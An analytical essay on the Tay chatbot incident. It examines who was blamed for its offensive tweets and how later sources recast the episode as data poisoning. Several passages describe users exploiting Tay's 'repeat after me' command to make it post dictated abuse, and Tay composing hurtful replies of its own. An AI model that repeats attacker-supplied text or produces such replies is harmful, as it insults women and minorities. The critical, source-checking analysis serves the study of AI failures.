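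But XiaoIce worked under different conditions. According to Model View Culture, XiaoIce's team had installed measures to screen out objectionable material. In November 2016 Microsoft confirmed that XiaoIce filtered certain topics but would not say whether these included politics (Lui, 2016, *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*). Other outlets had found that XiaoIce dodged questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. The confirmation came eight months after Tay's failure, so it does not establish which filters XiaoIce had in March.

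The Chinese networks were also less public than Twitter, according to Neff and Nagy, and New America points out that speech in China is more restricted. Much of the attraction of getting Tay to post something vile on Twitter was that a large audience could see it immediately.

In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent removed XiaoIce, which is called XiaoBing in Chinese, from its chat app after it told users that its "China dream is to go to America", Fortune (2017) reported. Microsoft could not have learned from this before launching Tay, but it suggests that XiaoIce's clean record had depended partly on its surroundings. That record was good evidence that people would enjoy talking to such a chatbot, but poor evidence that Tay would be safe on Twitter. Microsoft had made both chatbots and was well placed to know how the two settings differed.

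### An additional duty of care

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argued that failing to foresee a specific attack was no defence. Their argument concerned "learning software", meaning any software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. The code of ordinary software stays fixed after release, and somebody understands it well enough to trace and repair an error. Learning software keeps changing after release, often inside a neural network that its developers cannot readily interpret, so even competent developers cannot be confident about how it will behave.

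Miller and colleagues thought this uncertainty created "an additional burden of care". They argued that even if Microsoft's developers could not have foreseen this particular risk, the developers should have expected that Tay might do something unforeseen. "Ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse," they wrote, adapting the legal maxim. They took Lee's list of filters and stress tests as a sign that Microsoft had been well aware of possible harm.

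They demanded that developers control the environment in which learning software first learns, be open about what they do not know about a system, and test and filter it more than ordinary software. They also wanted lawmakers to protect the public, with something like the boards that review university experiments on human subjects. In Tay's case, they considered human monitoring for the first 24 hours the minimum, and believed it would have kept every offensive tweet from the public. This is too optimistic about tired moderators, but they argued more shrewdly that attackers who saw no results would probably have concluded that Tay was immune.

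Their argument applies to Tay only if Tay was learning software, which remains unproven. It isn't needed for the dictated tweets, because ordinary testing would have revealed that danger. The additional duty matters more for the undictated replies, if Tay picked those up from users. Applied strictly, the duty might keep any learning chatbot away from the public, because no amount of testing can rule out surprises. Miller and colleagues would probably have accepted much of that restriction, since they wrote in 2011 that they preferred artificial agents to be "boringly predictable".

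### How people assigned blame

Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay's behaviour and personality, each by a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They read the tweets for recurring themes and compared their impressions to catch anything the other had missed. Some Twitter users saw Tay as a victim, describing it as naive and saying that users had corrupted it, or that it had merely "held up a mirror" to society. Others saw it as a threat and compared it to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films.

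Commenters who saw Tay as a victim blamed users, millennials or humanity, while those who saw it as a threat blamed technology that had escaped human control. Some of the latter mentioned Microsoft, but as the creator of a monster. Nobody complains about a missing filter in the examples that Neff and Nagy print. Neff and Nagy found neither explanation satisfying and proposed the term "symbiotic agency" for behaviour that users and a program produce together. They did not report how common each theme was. Their sample is evidence of how people explain a machine's misbehaviour, but it can't establish what caused Tay's tweets, because the commenters had no access to Tay's code or logs.

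The press blamed users more often than Microsoft. In *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) found that 40% of 56 news stories held Twitter users responsible and 17% held Microsoft responsible. A third of the stories treated Tay as a person or a "baby robot" whom users had harmed. Only 12% presented the women and minorities Tay had insulted as the injured party. The sample was exploratory, and the researchers chose the outlets largely by their readership in Spain. They also found that reporters often repeated Lee's account of an attack, so the 40% figure does not independently confirm that account.

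### Whether the two explanations compete

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues distinguished responsibility from accountability. They considered users responsible for the messages they wrote, but held that only Microsoft was accountable for Tay's, meaning that it had to explain what had happened and prevent it from happening again. The Fusion reporter who described how 4chan and 8chan users shared the trick took a similar view, writing in a passage that Neff and Nagy quote that "this is on Microsoft too".

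Some users attacked Tay, and a gap in its design let the attack succeed. These explanations would conflict only if Microsoft had claimed that no reasonable precaution could have stopped the attack, and Lee conceded nearly the opposite when he called the gap an oversight. The attack doesn't explain some of Tay's tweets, though. The user who asked whether Ricky Gervais was an atheist was not attacking anyone. Tay's reply, which brought up Hitler, was entirely Microsoft's fault unless earlier abuse had taught Tay to do that, which nobody has shown.

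## How the explanation changed in later retellings

Most later writers repeated Microsoft's claim that users had coordinated. They usually added that the attackers had used the "repeat after me" command, which Microsoft had not mentioned, and that the abuse had changed what Tay learned, which Microsoft had only hinted at. Reporters published both additions within days of the launch. By 2020 security specialists were citing Tay as a case of data poisoning, although nobody had shown that it learned from its attackers.

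### "Taught" and "turned"

Headline writers in March 2016 favoured the verbs "taught" and "turned". The Verge wrote that Twitter "taught" Tay to be racist, and BuzzFeed News wrote that the internet "turned" it into a neo-Nazi. The AI Incident Database also lists CBS News's headline, in which Tay "turned into a Nazi", and Wired's "It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk". "Taught" implies that Tay learned from its users, while "turned" leaves open how the change happened. Some of these headlines, such as Wired's, which accused its readers, also blamed far more people than the "some users" Microsoft had accused.

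The Verge's article appeared before Microsoft emailed its statement, so the article's use of "taught" probably came from the launch slogan about Tay getting smarter. Other reporters attributed the idea to Microsoft. According to *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016), a news report of 24 March, the company blamed an "ill-willed campaign to teach her bad things". The emailed statement accused users of abusing Tay's "commenting skills" but did not mention teaching.

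In its headline, *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online* (2016), the Los Angeles Times also assumed that Tay had learned. The article itself was less kind to Microsoft, joking that the company had called the episode "all the fault of some really mean people" and quoting Hammond, the Northwestern computer scientist, who couldn't believe that Microsoft hadn't seen it coming. The headline conflicted with Hammond's own view, since he had objected in MIT Technology Review to using the word "learning" for what Tay did.

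The article from Santa Clara University, by contrast, criticized many stories for ignoring the people who had deliberately "polluted" Tay and treating the chatbot as a reflection of online conversation in general. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues found that reporters often repeated Lee's account of an attack, so this omission was far from universal.

Two early accounts attributed Tay's offensive tweets to both repetition and learning. On the day of the apology, Statt noted in *Microsoft apologizes for ‘offensive and hurtful tweets’ from its AI bot* that Lee had not explained the vulnerability in detail. Statt wrote that it was "generally believed" that /pol/ users had misused the "repeat after me" command, and that Tay had first parroted their language and later begun to adopt it. Two days later, Scherer wrote that Tay started by repeating what trolls said and soon "learned" to be offensive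 without a human goading it.

According to Thomas's timeline, users found the command more than 11 hours after Tay's first tweet, so the parroting cannot explain any offensive reply that Tay composed before then.

### IEEE Spectrum's history

Three years later, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), told the story as settled fact. It reported that a few hours after the launch, someone posted a link to Tay's account on 4chan and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. According to the article, the trolls exploited the "repeat after me" command in a "coordinated effort", and Tay also "internalized" some of their language and repeated it unprompted, as in the reply about Ricky Gervais and Hitler.

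The phrase "coordinated effort" came from Microsoft's emailed statement, but IEEE Spectrum used it without quotation marks or attribution, so readers could not tell that it was the company's own description of its failure. The magazine did not mention that a user had found the command by accident, hours after the first 4chan thread opened. It reported Quinn's criticism of the design but left out Lee's apology. Readers therefore learned that others blamed Microsoft, but not that Microsoft had admitted an oversight.

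IEEE Spectrum was right to add the command, since screenshots show that it worked. Its use of the Gervais reply as evidence of learning is much weaker, because users would have had to teach Tay something similar earlier in the day, and nobody has found such a message. Thomas's explanation, that Tay had fitted related words into a stock sentence pattern, doesn't require any teaching.

O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, a chapter in a book on the security of language models, closely follows IEEE Spectrum's wording, down to the verb "inundate". Its main change is to turn the "coordinated effort" into a "well-orchestrated campaign", although no evidence of an orchestrator had emerged in the meantime. The chapter also calls the episode one of the first examples of a vulnerability specific to language models. That description is odd, because the vulnerability was a command that copies text, and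 Coca-Cola's account had the same weakness in 2015 without any language model.

Some retellings stayed closer to the evidence. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a teaching case from the University of Texas, says only that the "repeat after me" command made it "particularly easy" to lure Tay into posting outrageous messages. That wording is consistent with Tay also posting offensive replies that no user had dictated.

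### Microsoft's later accounts

Soon after Tay failed, while Microsoft was promoting new tools for building bots, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a bot should be trustworthy, inclusive and respectful. "Tay was not up to these marks," he said, adding that it was back to the "drawing board", according to Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards*. Nadella was judging the product, which could have fallen short of those standards whether or not anybody attacked it.

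Microsoft never relaunched Tay. It released a successor, Zo, at the end of 2016, and in March 2017 Xuedong Huang, a senior AI researcher at the company, told a conference that "Tay is gone". According to IEEE Spectrum, Zo shut down conversations about politics and religion, and if a user persisted, it left with a line such as "im better than u bye". These restrictions went far beyond removing one command, which suggests that Microsoft had come to see a chatbot's own replies on sensitive subjects as a danger, although Lee had described a single vulnerability.

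Nadella went further at the London launch of his 2017 book, *Hit Refresh*. Shepherd's *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO* quoted him as saying that the episode had influenced Microsoft's design principles and that "we have to take accountability". He said the company's first task was to "foresee these attacks", but that making an AI system behave properly was also "our accountability". Nadella still called what had happened an attack, but he moved the blame towards Microsoft by accepting a continuing duty that covered the system's behaviour as a whole, whereas Lee had accepted responsibility for missing one possibility.

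Other Microsoft staff treated Tay mainly as a lesson. In July 2019 Diana Kelley, a cybersecurity executive, said learning from Tay had helped expand the team's knowledge. For *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, ITPro later interviewed Natasha Crampton, who was testing an internal standard for responsible AI that she expected to reach the whole company in 2021. ITPro itself described this work as partly about "righting the wrongs of the past", with Tay as the prime example.

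After Microsoft added AI to its Bing search engine and caught Google off guard, Fortune (2023) suggested that Tay's "abject failure" may have helped the company do so. In Fortune's version, Tay simply "mimicked" Twitter users who were being offensive on purpose.

### How Tay became a case of data poisoning

Microsoft's security staff had a different reason to retell the story. They wanted other companies to take attacks on AI seriously. In *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), Microsoft complained that many businesses had not examined the security of their machine learning systems. It announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a public catalogue of attack methods it had developed with the US non-profit research organisation MITRE and 11 other contributors. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* reported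 that Microsoft had drawn on its experience with Tay for the project.

The "Tay Poisoning" entry in Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, a copy of an early part of the catalogue, attributes the attack to "average users of Twitter". It states that they coordinated to deface Tay by poisoning the conversations it used as training data, which led it to generate more offensive material. The entry does not mention the "repeat after me" command.

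MITRE now keeps the case in ATLAS, the successor to the matrix, and revised its entry in August 2025. The entry now names the attackers as "4chan Users" and says they used the command to skew Tay's data. It lists Microsoft as the reporter of the incident, whereas the early entry listed nobody. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, a copy of the newer entry, lists the use of the command under "persistence", a security term for keeping a lasting hold on a system. But if Tay repeated a dictated sentence once and then discarded it, the attacker gained no lasting hold.

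Microsoft has Tay's logs, so its staff may know that the chatbot learned from the abuse. If they gave MITRE that information, its entry, which carries Microsoft's name, would be the best published evidence of learning. But the entry is probably another retelling, because it quotes no log and cites only public material, including Lee's apology and the IEEE Spectrum article. Its wording is also close to the article's. IEEE Spectrum wrote that Tay "internalized" the trolls' language and repeated it "unprompted", while MITRE refers to Tay's "internalization" of language that it "unpromptedly repeated".

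### What the label requires

Microsoft's guidance for sorting reports of security problems defines data poisoning as "corrupting the training data", so sending a chatbot offensive messages does not by itself count as poisoning. A sentence dictated to Tay, such as "The library closes at six", would be poisoning only if Tay kept it and it affected what Tay later told other people.

Another case in the catalogue comes with this kind of evidence. According to Hack Liberty's copy, the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Its researchers traced the rise to altered samples that somebody had uploaded to a virus-sharing site. Several security vendors then began to classify the files as that family, even though most of the files would not run. The researchers could point to the harmful samples and to the mistaken classifications that followed, but nobody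 has published both kinds of evidence for Tay.

Thomas had already used the word "poisoning" in March 2016, but more narrowly. On Exploring Possibility Space, he contradicted experts who said trolling had poisoned Tay, arguing that the poisoning began only when users found the command. Once he withdrew his claim that Tay absorbed the dictated text, his argument gave no reason to call either the trolling or the dictation "poisoning".

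*Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) repeated the claim Thomas had abandoned. It said that Tay would both parrot a dictated phrase and "learn" it, and that Tay went from calling humans "super cool" to hating everybody "in minutes". The dates in the paper's own table put more than 12 hours between those two tweets.

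The table's times also weaken the case that Tay was learning. They run from 8:32 p.m. on 23 March to 11:45 a.m. on 24 March, which fits the hours when Tay was online only if the clock was about 12 hours ahead of US Eastern time. In that case, Tay posted the three hostile tweets between about 9 p.m. and midnight Eastern, after the instructions for dictating tweets had appeared on /pol/, so users may have dictated them.

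Tay still appears in teaching material. eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*, part of an open textbook, describes it as a case in which malicious users "manipulated its learning process". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarizing a survey of organisations that use machine learning, reported that their concerns centred on data poisoning and suggested that this was probably because Tay was so well known.

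Two papers from 2025 use Tay as an example of data poisoning. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* opens its discussion of the subject with Tay, then warns that language models may absorb falsehoods that troll farms publish on the web. That warning doesn't depend on Tay, since it concerns text that developers collect for training, not messages sent to a chatbot in use. *Decoding the Black Box*, a paper on AI governance, relies more heavily on the example. It says the vulnerability was in Tay's "learning algorithm", a claim Lee never made, and blames a lack of safeguards against data poisoning and other hostile inputs.

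How the failure is labeled affects which remedy a developer would choose. A developer who thinks users poisoned Tay would screen the messages a chatbot learns from. That screening would not have stopped any of the tweets users dictated, because Tay could repeat a slur without learning anything.

### Recurring errors

| Error | Correction |
|---|---|
| Microsoft said that the vulnerability was the "repeat after me" command | Microsoft did not identify the vulnerability in its 2016 statements. Reporters and bloggers connected it with the command. |
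| Microsoft blamed users and accepted no responsibility | This is true of the emailed statement. A day later Lee took "full responsibility" for not foreseeing the attack. |
| Tay learned all its offensive tweets from users | Users dictated many of them word for word, and nobody has shown that Tay learned the others after its launch. |
| Users dictated all the offensive tweets | Tay composed or retrieved some replies itself, including those about the Holocaust and Ricky Gervais. |
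| Microsoft released a repaired Tay on 30 March | Microsoft said that it had activated Tay by accident during testing. |

Writers often imply the first error by quoting Lee on the "coordinated attack" and describing the command soon afterwards, as Rivas and colleagues do. The second error was hard to excuse even in 2016, because TechRadar had put the admission in a headline that year, *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown*. Fewer writers claim that users dictated everything, though Ottenheimer came close by writing "almost always".

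The mistake about 30 March appears in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* (Bishop, 2020), which argues that computers cannot understand anything. Bishop wrote that Microsoft had released a "patched" version of Tay, "only to see the same recalcitrant behaviours surface again", but the racist material did not return. The error helps Bishop's argument, because a repair that failed within hours would suggest that engineers could not fix Tay without giving it real understanding. Tay came back online by accident while Microsoft was still working on the repair, so its return is not evidence of that. Rivas and colleagues (2020) correctly described the return as an accident.
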